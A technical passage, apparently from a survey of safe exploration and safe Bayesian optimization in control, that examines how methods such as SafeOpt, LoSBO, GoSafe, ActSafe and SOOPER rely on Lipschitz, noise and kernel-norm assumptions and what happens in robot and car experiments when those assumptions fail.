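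The standard theory requires many samples because it treats the two bounds at each grid point as separate quantities to determine. For 1,000 grid points, $\nu = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 0.001$, it requires 21,338 functions. In the example, only 41 of them touched the bounds anywhere. A refinement called wait-and-judge counts these functions after sampling and adjusts the required sample size. It needed a final set of 674 functions and drew 1,877 in total. The bounds were also tighter over most of the domain, since the largest and smallest values in a smaller sample tend to be less extreme.

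This approach can handle functions with jumps, which have no Lipschitz constant, as long as the sampled functions have such jumps too. However, it requires a much stronger assumption, that the unknown function follows the same distribution as the adjusted samples after each round. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this distribution generally differs from the Bayesian posterior, which follows from the original distribution by the rules of probability. The engineer must therefore accept the adjustment rule as part of the model. As with the estimate of $B$, the probability is an average over functions.

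The safety theorem also bounds the failure probability of each round separately. At $\nu = 0.1$, adding up these probabilities gives no guarantee after ten rounds. A 90% guarantee over 20 rounds would need $\nu = 0.005$ and roughly 20 times as many samples. On a real Furuta pendulum, which balances on a rotating arm, the algorithm tuned two feedback gains over 20 experiments. The pendulum swayed much less by the end, and no experiment exceeded the limits on the two angles.

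### How the model and the safe zone improve each other

With valid constants, a learner can enlarge its safe set by improving its model, and a larger safe set gives it more data for the model. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* analyses where this process ends. In the paper, the model assigns a set of possible next states to each state-action pair. A feasible zone is a set of these pairs whose states all satisfy the constraint, and from which every possible next state has an allowed action in the zone. The paper's algorithm, SEE, repeats two steps.

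1. It computes the largest feasible zone under the current model.
2. It tries everything in that zone and removes possibilities from the model. Inside the zone, only the observed next states remain. Outside, SEE removes next states that no function with Lipschitz constant $L$ could produce, given everything else in the model.

The sets of possible next states can only shrink, so a feasible zone stays feasible and can only grow. With finitely many states and actions, the process must stop at a zone and model that the paper calls an equilibrium, where the model allows no larger zone and the zone yields no new information. The paper also proves that a zone already the largest for its model can grow only if the model rules out something outside it. Data from inside the zone can do this only with a continuity assumption.

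Removing every impossible next state would require solving an NP-hard problem, so SEE uses a simpler test that misses some of them. The result is still safe, but the final zone may be smaller than necessary.

The first experiment used a cart whose position, speed and acceleration are whole numbers. Its exact Lipschitz constant is $\sqrt 3 \approx 1.73$.

| Assumed $L$ | Rounds until nothing changed | Share of the largest truly safe zone |
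|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

Overestimating $L$ by 16% stopped the exploration almost completely. The grid causes part of this drop. After the learner observes one transition, a combination one grid step away has nine possible next states for any $L$ from 1.73 up to just below 2, but 13 for $L = 2$. The feedback between model and zone also amplifies small differences, because a zone that doesn't grow in the first rounds provides no data for later ones.

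The starting knowledge matters for the same reason. With exact knowledge of the dynamics within two steps of the resting state, SEE found the entire safe zone, even when the initial model allowed errors of up to ten steps elsewhere. With exact knowledge only within one step, it found 0.44% of the zone.

On the pendulum, SEE found 52% of the largest safe zone. Raising the limit for torque from 2 to 3 reduced that share to about 10%, while raising the limit for the state from 3 to 4 did not change it. An engineer with limited time would do better to measure the effect of the torque precisely. On a simulated unicycle with three state variables, SEE found 96% of the safe zone.

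SEE never violated a constraint in these tests, which is expected because $L$ was valid, there was no noise, and the initial model always contained the true next state. Disturbances would leave some uncertainty even inside the zone, and exploration could stop earlier.

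## What happens when the assumptions are false

A learner whose safety proof rests on a false assumption may still avoid accidents, because the worst case the proof guards against may never occur. Experiments can measure how often accidents happen, which matters because most implementations of SafeOpt, the algorithm that expands a safe set using GP error bounds, run with constants that no theorem supports.

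### A multiplier of 2

SafeOpt's safety depends on the confidence multiplier $\beta$. Fiedler and colleagues found that every implementation they knew of replaced the theorem's formula for it with a heuristic, usually a fixed number such as 2, 3 or 4.

To test a multiplier of 2, they generated 100 random functions with an RKHS norm of exactly 10. The theorem's multiplier is the norm bound plus a noise term, so it is at least 10 for these functions. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings, fitted a GP to each with the correct kernel and noise level, and checked whether the function stayed within two standard deviations of the GP's mean everywhere. On average, the bound failed on 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets.

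The failures were very unevenly distributed across functions. Their standard deviation was 3,882, close to the maximum of about 4,450 possible with this average. The bound must therefore have failed on nearly all data sets for some functions and on very few for most others. If an engineer's robot has one of the bad functions, the bound will fail far more often than average.

A wrong error bound causes an accident only if the learner then tries an unsafe setting. Fiedler and colleagues therefore also ran the full algorithm 10,000 times on each of 100 functions with norm 10. The table compares the fixed multiplier with a computable, theoretically valid formula with three values of the norm bound $B$. The last column shows their own algorithm, LoSBO. Performance is the true value of the setting the model predicts to be best, scaled so that 0% is the safety threshold and 100% is the function's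 maximum.

| | $\beta = 2$ | $B = 2.5$ (too low) | $B = 10$ (correct) | $B = 20$ (too high) | LoSBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation, average | 3.95% | 0.859% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs with a violation, worst function | 28.62% | 13.38% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs that never started exploring | 1.93% | 3.16% | 30.40% | 68.34% | 0.018% |
| Final performance | 88.75% | 88.76% | 82.45% | 76.69% | 90.90% |

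With $B = 2.5$, the average violation rate was below the 1% allowed by the chosen failure probability. But the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, and on the worst function more than one run in eight had violations. A test based only on the average would have accepted this norm bound, although it was four times too small.

The correct norm bound prevented all violations but often left the learner stuck at its starting point. The GP assumed a noise variance of 0.01, so one reading leaves a standard deviation of about 0.1 at the measured setting. Multiplying that by at least 10 puts the lower bound about 1.0 or more below the mean. If the starting point is only 0.8 above the threshold, the learner can't certify any neighbour from that reading. The required margin is at least 2.0 for $B = 20$ but only 0.2 for $\beta = 2$.

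Finding a good multiplier by trial and error would cause the accidents that the method is meant to prevent. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that SafeOpt with a fixed multiplier is a cautious optimizer and does not enforce a hard constraint. This conclusion fits both their results and the successful robot experiments, since a method that fails in 4% of runs can easily complete a few runs without an accident.

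### A norm bound nobody can check

Even with the computable formula, the engineer still has to supply $B$. In their paper for control engineers, Fiedler and colleagues say that the safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms can't currently be ensured in practice while it depends on $B$. Choosing a very large $B$ doesn't solve this, because the engineer has no reference point for what counts as large.

Tokmak and colleagues found the same trade-off on a function with norm 5. With the norm bound set to $B = 1$, SafeOpt tried unsafe settings, and with $B = 25$ it did not find the best setting in the time allowed. On simulated control tasks, a small bound led to frequent violations, including crashes of a lunar lander, while a large one mostly led to slow exploration or an early stop.

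They also tested their own estimate of $B$ on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10. The estimate was too low for two of them (1%), within the 10% the theorem allows. But the test functions were random sums of kernel functions, like the ones the algorithm generates to make its estimate, so the test doesn't show how well the method works on a real safety function.

### LoSBO: safety from a slope limit and a noise limit

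Fiedler and colleagues propose removing the GP from the safety calculation. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization (LoSBO), certifies settings using only the cone bound from $L$ and $E$, so each reading $y$ can add a ball of radius $(y - E - h)/L$ to the certified set. The GP only helps choose which certified setting to measure next. If $L$ and $E$ are valid, the guarantee is deterministic, and no choice of kernel, lengthscale or $\beta$ can invalidate it, even if the engineer changes them during a run. Using $\beta = 2$ in LoSBO is therefore harmless, because $\beta$ only affects how ambitious the exploration is.

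LoSBO had no violations and the best final performance in the table. In further comparisons, with 20 measurements per run, it also outperformed SafeOpt with the correct $B$ on both smooth and rougher functions. Fiedler and colleagues attribute this to the optimistic value of $\beta$, which speeds up the search without affecting safety.

Two features of these further comparisons helped LoSBO. The learner started at a random point in the same safe region as the best setting, so it never had to cross an unsafe gap. The starting value was also at least $E$ above the threshold, which is roughly the margin LoSBO needs to begin. Here $E = 0.02$, whereas SafeOpt needs a margin of about 1.0 with $B = 10$.

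The safety result also depends on $L$. Fiedler and colleagues set it to 1.1 times the steepest slope they found by evaluating the true function on a fine grid, which no engineer could do with an unknown function. The tests therefore compare LoSBO, given a nearly exact $L$, with methods given a wrong $B$ or $\beta$. They do not show how often LoSBO would fail with a wrong $L$.

In the further comparisons, the noise never exceeded 0.01 and $E$ was twice that, which left a margin of at least 0.01 to allow for error in $L$. If a reading is 0.5 above the threshold, LoSBO certifies a radius of $0.48/L$, while the true value at the measured point is at least 0.49 above the threshold. In the worst case, the certified points are then safe only if the assumed $L$ is at most 2% too low. For a reading 0.05 above the threshold, the tolerance is 25%. An $L$ that is too low is therefore most dangerous in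 the early steps, when the readings are high and the certified radius is large.

LoSBO also lacks a guarantee that it will explore everything it could safely reach. SafeOpt's proof relies on narrower GP intervals to expand the safe set, but in LoSBO narrower intervals don't tighten the safety bound. Suppose $h = 0$, $L = 3$, the grid spacing is 0.05 and $E = 0.05$. Certifying the next setting then requires a reading of at least 0.20 at the current one. If the true value there is 0.18 and the noise is near zero, the GP estimate can be almost exact and the current setting can still count as a potential expander, but the certified set never grows. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO can get stuck in some cases, though they didn't observe it.

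On one-dimensional functions, the grid-free variant LoS-GP-UCB performed slightly worse than LoSBO but better than SafeOpt with the correct $B$. Fiedler and colleagues also ran it on standard test functions with two, six and ten dimensions, but compared it only with random search there. They again took $L$ from a fine grid.

### Impacts and instability

The cone bound needs a finite slope between any two settings, and contact between solid objects can make the slope very large. Suppose a robot swings its hand over the edge of a table, and the contact force must not exceed 20 newtons. Above 5 centimetres the hand clears the edge and the force is zero, but just below that height it hits the edge with 80 newtons. Readings at 10, 8 and 6 centimetres are all zero, so they are consistent with any slope limit. If the assumed limit is 10 newtons per centimetre, the reading at 6 centimetres certifies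 every height down to 4 centimetres, and the hand may hit the table on the next trial.

Replacing the force constraint with a required clearance of, say, 1 centimetre solves this problem, because clearance changes gradually with swing height. This works only if the engineer knows where the edge is or can measure the distance to it.

Instability causes a similar problem without any contact. Tokmak and colleagues give the example $x_{k+1} = a x_k$, where the state returns to zero for $a = 0.9999$ and moves away exponentially for $a = 1.0001$. Suppose the state starts at 1 and must not exceed 2 after 1,000 steps. The final state is $a^{1000}$, and its slope with respect to $a$ is $1000\,a^{999}$. This slope is at most 0.044 for $a$ up to 0.99, but it is about 2,000 at $a \approx 1.0007$, where the final state reaches 2.

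An engineer who has seen only settings up to 0.99 might choose $L = 10$ and consider it very cautious. A reading at $a = 0.9$ then appears to certify every setting up to $a = 1.1$, where the state would grow by a factor of more than $10^{41}$. With the valid limit of $L = 2{,}000$, the same reading certifies a radius of only 0.001. Longer experiments also need a larger $L$, so a constant from short trials may not be valid for long ones.

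### Rare large errors and correlated errors

One reading outside the noise bound is enough to invalidate the cone proof, because a certified setting stays certified even if later readings are lower. This happened in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025), where Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues tuned a real car's steering controller with a version of LoSBO that handles several constraints. The optimizer received false readings because of flaws in the communication protocol, and the team recovered the correct values from the logs only afterwards.

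The car had no safety violation in any of the 28 test rounds, and Menn and colleagues describe the method as robust to these errors, but the proof doesn't support that description. In their first experiment, the slope limit for the car's distance from its planned path was 4 metres over the full range of the controller parameter. With the noise bound of 0.1 metres from their simulations, a reading 0.5 metres too high extends the certified radius by $(0.5 - 0.1)/4 = 0.1$, a tenth of the parameter's range, beyond what the true value justifies. The car may have stayed safe because the false readings were too low or because the function was flatter than assumed.

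If the engineer can bound the number of false readings, they can repair the proof. When at most one reading in a run is false, the learner can require two separate readings to each certify a new setting, since at least one of them is correct. This slows exploration, and the bound is hard to verify. After 200 readings without an outlier, the 95% upper confidence bound on the outlier rate is still about 1.5%.

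GP models spread the effect of an outlier. After 20 readings at one setting, each has a weight of about 0.05, so an error of 0.5 shifts the mean by 0.025. They are more vulnerable to errors that occur together, because the probabilistic bounds rely on errors largely cancelling. Suppose every error has a standard deviation of 0.1, and any two errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the sensor warms up. The average of 100 readings then has a standard deviation of

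$$0.1\sqrt{0.5 + 0.5/100} \approx 0.071,$$

compared with 0.01 for independent errors. The learner would assume that it had reduced the noise tenfold when it had reduced it by less than a third. A cone bound doesn't have this problem, because it never relies on errors cancelling.

Teutsch and colleagues extend their kernel bound to correlated noise. The noise term becomes proportional to $\sqrt{a(x)^\top C\,a(x)}$, where $a(x)$ contains the weights of the readings and the matrix $C$ describes the size and correlation of the errors. In the example, with 1,000 grid points and a failure probability of 1%, the noise term increases from 0.05 to 0.36, excluding the small correction for inputs between grid points. The engineer needs only an upper bound on $C$, but has to obtain it from knowledge of the sensor.

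### Delay, hidden state and change over time

Proofs about dynamics assume that the next state depends only on the measured state, the current action and a bounded disturbance. A delay breaks this assumption. The earlier drone, falling at 2 metres per second with no disturbance, needed 0.40 metres to stop at full thrust. If its motors are off and respond 0.1 seconds late, it falls another 0.25 metres and speeds up to 2.98 metres per second. It then needs 0.89 metres to stop, for a total of 1.14 metres, almost three times the certified height.

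Adding recent actions to the state repairs the proof, because the next state again depends only on known quantities. But each added action increases the number of dimensions, and the data needed can grow exponentially with that number. Some hidden quantities also have no sensor. The crashes that Li and colleagues attributed to low batteries involve a quantity missing from the model, because a certificate based on position and speed assumes that the motors can still deliver full thrust.

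If the system changes over time, old readings stop being valid evidence, but SafeOpt and LoSBO keep old certificates forever. A sudden change, such as the one caused by the fan in Fisac and colleagues' drone test, can also make a disturbance bound too small.

A gradual change is easier to handle. If $f$ can change by at most $q$ per round at any setting, a reading from round $i$ gives the following lower bound in round $n$:

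$$f_n(x) \ge y_i - E - L\,\|x - z_i\| - q\,(n - i).$$

If the safety value can change by at most $q = 0.01$ per round, a reading that is 0.5 above the threshold after subtracting the noise bound $E$ certifies its own setting for 50 rounds. The certified set then shrinks unless the learner repeats old measurements, which leaves fewer rounds for exploration. The proof also assumes that $q$ limits future change, which past data can't establish.

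### Between samples and inside the computer

A controller that checks the constraint ten times per second can miss a violation between two checks. The proof for discrete steps still holds, but only for the sampled states. If a drone's acceleration never exceeds $A$, its height between two samples can fall below the straight line joining them by at most $A\,\Delta t^2/8$, where $\Delta t$ is the time between samples. With $A = 10$ metres per second squared, that is 1.25 centimetres at ten samples per second but 31 centimetres at two. Adding this amount to the safety threshold extends the guarantee to the time between samples.

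Rounding can invalidate a formula that is correct on paper. In single precision, a common number format on graphics processors, numbers just below 1 are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart. For two inputs separated by 0.0001 lengthscales, the squared exponential kernel is $1 - 5 \times 10^{-9}$, which the computer rounds to 1. The two inputs then have identical rows in the kernel matrix, and a model that assumes exact readings can't invert it. Programs often add a small number to the diagonal to avoid this. This changes the estimator, so the engineer has to use an error bound that applies to the new one.

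Optimization solvers also stop at a finite tolerance, so a plan computed with a constraint tolerance of $10^{-6}$ may lie slightly outside the certified set. Double precision and a small extra margin usually solve these problems with little overhead, if the engineer calculates how far an error can spread through the rest of the computation.

### Constraints that leave out the hazard

A system can crash even when every assumption is true, because the theorem guarantees only the constraint that the engineer wrote down. Berkenkamp's quadrotor crashed when its only constraint was a minimum level of performance.

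Menn and colleagues avoided a similar problem with the car. Their first constraint limited its distance from the planned path to 2 metres. In simulation, some controller settings kept the car close to the path through the corners but made it oscillate on the straights. The team therefore added a test to each round on the longest straight, at about 55 kilometres per hour. The program gave the controller a false reading that the car was 1 metre off its path. The car's turning rate then had to stay below 0.2 radians per second, which excluded the oscillating settings.

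This test covers only one disturbance at one speed, so a setting that passes might still oscillate at higher speeds or on a wet road. The team had found the hazard by looking at simulated runs, and no calculation based on the first constraint would have revealed it.

### Bounds that tolerate some error

Some assumptions can be weakened in advance, at a known cost. Fiedler and colleagues point out that LoSBO's proof doesn't need a Lipschitz constant as such. It needs only a known function $\phi$ for which $f(x') \ge f(x) - \phi(d(x,x'))$. They require $\phi$ to start at zero and be continuous, but the same argument works with $\phi(s) = J + Ls$, which also allows drops of up to $J$ in total. The certified radius is then

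$$r = \frac{y - E - h - J}{L}.$$

If unmodelled friction can reduce the clearance by up to 0.05 metres, setting $J = 0.05$ restricts the learner only slightly. For the arm at the table, $J$ would have to be 80 newtons, but the margin is only 20, so the learner can't certify any new setting. This is safe but makes exploration impossible.

GP bounds can tolerate a similar error. Suppose the true function is $f = q + r$, where $q$ satisfies the norm bound and $|r(x)| \le \varepsilon$ everywhere. The part $r$ affects the result in two ways, through the value at $x$ and through the readings. If $\eta(x)$ is an error bound for $q$ that depends only on the measured inputs and not on the values read there, then

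$$|f(x) - \mu_n(x)| \le \eta(x) + \varepsilon\,\Big(1 + \sum_i |a_i(x)|\Big).$$

When all readings are at one setting, their weights add up to about 1, so the extra term is about $2\varepsilon$. In the earlier example of extrapolation from two close readings, the weights were −0.99 and 1.98, so the extra term is almost $4\varepsilon$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ usually requires a larger $B$, because $q$ has to follow $f$ more closely. The engineer therefore has to justify both $\varepsilon$ and $B$, and the pair may be no easier to find than $B$ alone.

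Other work on misspecified GPs has different goals. Tokmak and colleagues describe a method by Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) that gradually shortens the lengthscale and raises the norm bound until the model is rich enough to contain the true function. The method doesn't indicate when the model has reached that point, so the learner could try unsafe settings before then. For the same reason, Fiedler and colleagues reject this and related approaches for hard constraints. Teutsch and colleagues list a wrong kernel or norm bound as a remaining limitation of their own results.

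### Detection and retreat

A learner can repeat the pairwise check of $L$ and $E$ after every reading. SafeOpt can also detect an error without extra computation, because if the intersection of its intervals is empty, at least one interval is wrong. To check a norm bound $B$, the learner can compute the smallest norm of any function that fits the readings within a hard noise limit. If this norm exceeds $B$, either $B$ or the noise limit is wrong.

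These checks can still come too late. In the stability example, every reading up to $a = 0.99$ is consistent with $L = 10$, and the first reading that contradicts it comes from an experiment that has already gone wrong. A test flight of one choice of settings often returns only one number, after the drone has landed or crashed.

When a check fails, the learner should also withdraw the certificates that depended on the false constant. Neither SafeOpt nor LoSBO does this. If only $L$ was wrong, the initial safe set and every setting with a reading of at least $h + E$ are still safe, and the learner can rebuild the rest of the safe set with a larger $L$. If $E$ was wrong, only the initial safe set is still certain to be safe.

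For a moving system, detection has to come early enough for the backup policy to work. Fisac and colleagues' online check managed this when the fan disturbed their drone. But the backup policy may depend on the same false assumption as the learner. In the earlier example, a car drives towards a wall at 10 metres per second. Its certificate assumes that it can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it may wait until it is 10 metres from the wall to brake. If the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 4, the car needs 12.5 metres. The first hard braking reveals the error, but by then the car cannot avoid hitting the wall, at about 4.5 metres per second.

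A brief braking test 50 metres from the wall would have revealed the same error while the car still had plenty of room to stop. The learner could then have recalculated its safe set with the lower value. The test is useful only if the road is no more slippery near the wall than where the test took place.

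## Use on robots and in high-dimensional simulation

Engineers have run safe learning methods on drones, pendulums and model cars, and in simulations where the policy is a large neural network. Almost all of these runs break at least one assumption of the theorem behind the method, often because valid constants would have kept the learner from exploring. The relevance of an accident-free run to the proof depends on which assumptions the engineers kept.

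### Tuning a quadrotor

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, ran SafeOpt on a real robot for the first time. The robot was a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, and the algorithm tuned its control in one horizontal direction. The controller chose the pitch angle

$$u = k_1(x - r) + k_2\,\dot x,$$

where $x$ is the position, $r$ the target and $\dot x$ the speed. In each flight the target jumped by 1 metre, and a score over five seconds penalised position error, speed, tilt, rotation and control effort. A pair of gains counted as safe if its score reached a threshold. The idea was that an unstable controller nearly always scores badly if the flight is long enough.

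The threshold has to lie slightly below the score of the starting controller, or the algorithm can't certify anything near it. (The printed formula puts it 5% above that score, which would make the starting controller itself unsafe, so the formula probably contains a sign error.)

This version of SafeOpt certifies settings from the GP's lower bound alone, so it has to find potential expanders differently. To test a certified setting, it updates the GP with an imaginary reading equal to the upper bound there and checks whether any new setting could then be certified. Testing every certified setting on a grid of 10,000 would be slow, so the algorithm starts with the most uncertain one and stops at the first expander it finds.

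After 30 flights, the drone reached its target quickly and smoothly, and no flight had scored below the threshold. A standard optimizer would have begun with gains of (0.1, 0.1), which make the drone unstable.

SafeOpt's safety proof doesn't need the Lipschitz rule, so it would still apply if the GP bounds were valid. However, Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed the confidence multiplier at 2 and chose the kernel by judgement. Their lengthscale of 0.05 was a cautious choice for gains that ranged over 0.7, but they had no bound on the function's norm. Even if the 30 flights had been independent trials, the absence of failures would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5% per flight. The constraint also described safety poorly, as the team's later crash showed.

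### Interrupting a trial to cross an unsafe gap

SafeOpt can never reach a second safe region on the far side of an unsafe gap. *GoSafe* avoids this limitation because a trial on a robot takes time, so a supervising program can switch controllers before the robot violates a constraint. To switch safely, the program needs information on which controller can recover from which state.

The algorithm therefore certifies pairs of a controller setting $a$ and a starting state $x$. The value $g(a,x)$ is the lowest safety value along the whole path from $x$ under $a$, and it must not fall below zero. If $\ell_n(a,x)$ is a lower bound on this value for a certified pair, another pair $(a',x')$ joins the safe set when

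$$\ell_n(a,x) - L_a\|a-a'\| - L_x\big(\|x-x'\| + \mu\big) \ge 0.$$

Here $L_a$ and $L_x$ are Lipschitz constants for changes of setting and state, and $\mu$ is the largest distance from any state to the state grid. With several constraints, each must pass this test. For example, if $\ell_n = 0.5$, $L_a = 10$, $L_x = 2$ and $\mu = 0.05$, the same setting can recover from any grid state within 0.20 of $x$. A setting that differs from it by 0.03 is certified only for grid states within 0.05 of $x$.

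The search has three stages:

1. The algorithm runs SafeOpt from the robot's normal starting state.
2. When that search is exhausted, it also varies the starting state, which shows where each backup controller works.
3. It then tries settings that it has not certified, starting from a state with a known backup. If the state reaches the border of the certified region, a certified controller takes over for the rest of the trial.

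If the trial ends without an interruption, the algorithm adds the new setting to the safe set and returns to the first stage to explore around it. An interrupted setting may still be safe, so the algorithm can try it again once the certified region has grown.

The method assumes that the dynamics, rewards and constraints are Lipschitz continuous and that a bound on the RKHS norm is known. The Lipschitz constant $L_x$ can be very large for an unstable system. The safety proof also assumes continuous monitoring, so a program that receives only 50 measurements per second, as in the hardware test, must intervene some distance before the border. *GoSafe* proves that the search finds the best setting, but only for cases where that setting's path stays inside the region of states that the robot can safely learn to recover from.

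In the hardware test, the algorithm tuned two feedback gains that balance the pole of a Furuta pendulum. It used 20 trials for the first stage and 100 for the second. Most trials in the third stage ended early, but the backup controller kept the pole balanced each time. The algorithm eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller. The whole procedure was run several times, and the pole never fell. A competing optimizer that tolerates failures found a similar controller in both of its runs, one with 28 trials and ten failures and the other with 18 trials and seven failures.

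These runs kept the backup mechanism but changed much of the rest. The experiment fixed $\beta$ at 3, or a confidence multiplier of about 1.7 in the paper's notation. After an interrupted trial, the program gave the GP values of zero for both reward and safety, although neither had been measured. To save trials, it searched for new regions only from the normal starting state.

### Computing time on a robot arm

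A successor called GoSafeOpt was designed to scale further. Baumann and colleagues reused its simulated seven-joint Franka arm to compare SafeOpt with their method based on local averages. The arm had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. Although the arm has many state variables, the algorithms tuned only two weights, from which a standard formula computes the controller.

After 410 trials, SafeOpt needed more than an hour on a laptop to choose the next setting. The averaging method took 12.5 seconds but had certified a smaller region, at least partly because of its constants. With $L = 1.75$ and an averaging distance of 0.5, its error bound cannot fall below $1.75 \times 0.5 = 0.875$. Both methods found better controllers, but the paper does not report the number of violations.

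### ActSafe: from Gaussian processes to images

Tuning two gains leaves the structure of the controller unchanged. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) instead learns a model of the dynamics and uses it to train a whole policy. Its constraint limits only the expected total cost of an episode, to at most $d$.

The algorithm keeps a set $\mathcal{M}_n$ of all dynamics models that fit the data. It is pessimistic about safety and uses the highest expected cost under any of these models,

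$$P_n(\pi) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{M}_n} J_c(\pi, f).$$

The algorithm explores optimistically by choosing the safe policy that could visit the most uncertain states and actions under the most favourable model. After enough exploration, it switches to maximizing reward.

The theory assumes normally distributed disturbances with standard deviation $\sigma$, Lipschitz dynamics and costs, an RKHS norm bound and at least one safe starting policy. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every episode's policy then meets the cost limit. A new policy $\pi$ joins the safe set if some policy $\pi'$ in it satisfies $P_n(\pi') + D(\pi,\pi') \le d$. For an episode of $T$ steps with costs of at most $C_{\max}$ per step, the distance $D$ is the expected sum over all steps of

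$$\min\{L_c\Delta_t,\; 2C_{\max}\} + T C_{\max}\min\{L_f\Delta_t/\sigma,\; 1\},$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the difference between the two policies' actions, and $L_c$ and $L_f$ are the Lipschitz constants of the cost and the dynamics.

This rule permits only tiny changes. Let $T = 100$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and all other constants be 1. If the actions differ by 0.001 at every step, $D$ is about 100, as much as the highest possible cost of an episode. To reduce $D$ to 1, the difference must shrink to 0.00001. Larger disturbances allow larger changes, because they make the two actions' outcomes harder to tell apart.

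The practical version drops the rule and accepts any policy that meets the cost limit under all plausible models, so it needs no distance between policies. An accepted policy is still safe if the true dynamics are among those models. The proof's limit on exploration time is also too large to be useful in practice. It is at least 29 million episodes for two state variables, ten-step episodes, $\sigma = 0.1$, a tolerance of 1 and one expansion of the safe set, even before counting the confidence multiplier and the information gain.

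As and colleagues first tested the algorithm with GP models on a simulated pendulum and a cart with a pole. It incurred no cost on either task in ten episodes of exploration. A version that relied on the model's mean prediction and an exploration method without safety constraints both incurred costs, but they ended with higher rewards than the safe algorithm.

The implementation differs from the theorem even here. It simulates random paths through the GP model, takes the worst one and adds a large penalty if its cost exceeds the limit. The pendulum's limit also doesn't fit the theory, because no starting policy can satisfy it exactly. Any angular speed above 6 has a cost and the allowed total is zero, but normally distributed disturbances always leave some chance of exceeding 6.

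To train a 750,000-parameter policy for control from camera images, As and colleagues replaced the GP with an ensemble of neural networks that predict a compressed version of the image. Instead of calculating the worst case, they multiplied the disagreement between the networks by a weight and added it to the predicted cost. The proof would require a large enough weight, but they tuned it like any other training parameter. The learner also collected data without a safety penalty for the first 200,000 of its 5 million training steps, because an untrained network can't predict what is dangerous. On a real robot, those steps would need supervision or a protected test area.

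The simulated navigation tasks limited total cost to 25 per 1,000 steps. If each unsafe step adds 1 to the total, a learner can take 25 unsafe steps in every episode and still meet this limit. After the initial data collection, ActSafe exceeded the limit much less often than three other algorithms, including CPO, though one of them earned slightly more reward. In three harder tasks with sparse rewards, it exceeded the limit once. When a simulated humanoid robot had to walk between poles, ActSafe again had far fewer violations than the unconstrained explorer. These results show that pessimism about the model helps at this scale, but they don't extend the GP guarantee to neural networks.

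### Learning from an existing policy

ActSafe needs a safe way to start, and engineers often have a cautious policy from a simulator or old data that can serve. SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, uses such a policy as a fallback and as a source of experience. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic prediction of the further cost if the learner acts once and the old policy then takes over. If the total is below the limit, the learner may act. For example, with a limit of 10 and a cost of 4 so far, the learner may act if the predicted further cost is 5, but the old policy takes over if it is 7.

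The learner trains on simulated episodes that end whenever the old policy would have to take over. It then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the old policy would be expected to earn from that point. This encourages the learner to avoid takeovers only when it can do better by itself.

The pessimistic prediction adds a penalty for model uncertainty to the cost of each step. The proof sets the weight of this penalty to

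$$\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_s})\,\beta_N}{\sigma},$$

where $d_s$ is the number of state variables and $\bar C$ is the larger of the highest cost per step and the bound on the kernel. With $\bar C = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$, $d_s = 4$, $\beta_N = 5$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the weight is 14,850. An uncertainty of 0.001 then adds about 15 to the predicted cost of a step that can really cost at most 1, so the learner needs an extremely accurate model before it may act.

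According to the safety theorem, the expected cost of every episode stays within the limit, but the switching rule doesn't ensure this when outcomes are random. Suppose the limit is 1 and an action has a 10% chance of leading to an unavoidable cost of 9. The expected cost is 0.9, so the rule allows the action. If the cost doesn't occur, the accumulated cost is still zero and the rule allows the same action again. With up to ten such attempts, the episode's expected cost is about 5.9, ignoring discounting. The problem is small when disturbances are small, because the actual cost then stays close to the prediction. The algorithm could fix the problem by counting each action's expected cost toward the limit even when the cost doesn't occur.

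The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Training began with a policy from a physics simulator. Over five runs, the average cost stayed within the limit throughout training, and the car ended with roughly twice the reward of the original policy. An ensemble of neural networks supplied the uncertainty estimates, so the test didn't use the norm bound directly. The car's motors and the motion-tracking system also had delays, which the theory doesn't account for.

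In simulation, SOOPER stayed within the cost limit on five tasks whose dynamics differed from those used to train the old policy. It still did so when its actions, which ranged from −1 to 1, were disturbed by random errors of up to 0.25. It also learned to swing up a pole from three consecutive images of 64 by 64 pixels, using a model that predicted the output of an already trained image encoder.

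A good earlier policy also speeds up learning. In one navigation task, the target was half as wide as the one the earlier policy had learned to reach. Falling back on that policy worked better than braking, although both met the cost limit. Learners that started from scratch had not converged after 200 episodes.

Vignola and colleagues also require a safe starting policy, which must meet the cost limit with a margin for every dynamics function close enough to a prior model. For example, if the kernel's value at each point is 1 and $B = 0.05$ metres, the policy has to tolerate an error of 5 centimetres in each position coordinate at every step. Their algorithm requires each policy to maximize reward while gathering a minimum amount of information, so there is no exploration bonus to tune. They also report safe learning on a real robot, using the sampling idea without the hundreds of millions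 of functions that the proof can require.

Industrial processes are a slower-moving application. In *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026), a learner had to keep the levels of three water tanks between 45% and 87%. It had no violations in five rounds totaling about 2,000 seconds. Without the safety layer, one level fell to 44.8%, only slightly below the limit, so the comparison was not a hard test.

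### What the experiments enforced

The table includes the steering controller that Menn and colleagues tuned on a real car because it is one of the few hardware tests whose certificates came directly from a Lipschitz constant and a noise bound.

| Method and source | System | What the algorithm tuned or learned | What the experiment enforced | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, Berkenkamp and colleagues | Real quadrotor | 2 gains | GP lower bound with a multiplier of 2 | None in 30 flights |
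| *GoSafe* | Real Furuta pendulum | 2 gains | GP bound with fixed $\beta$, and a backup controller | The pole never fell |
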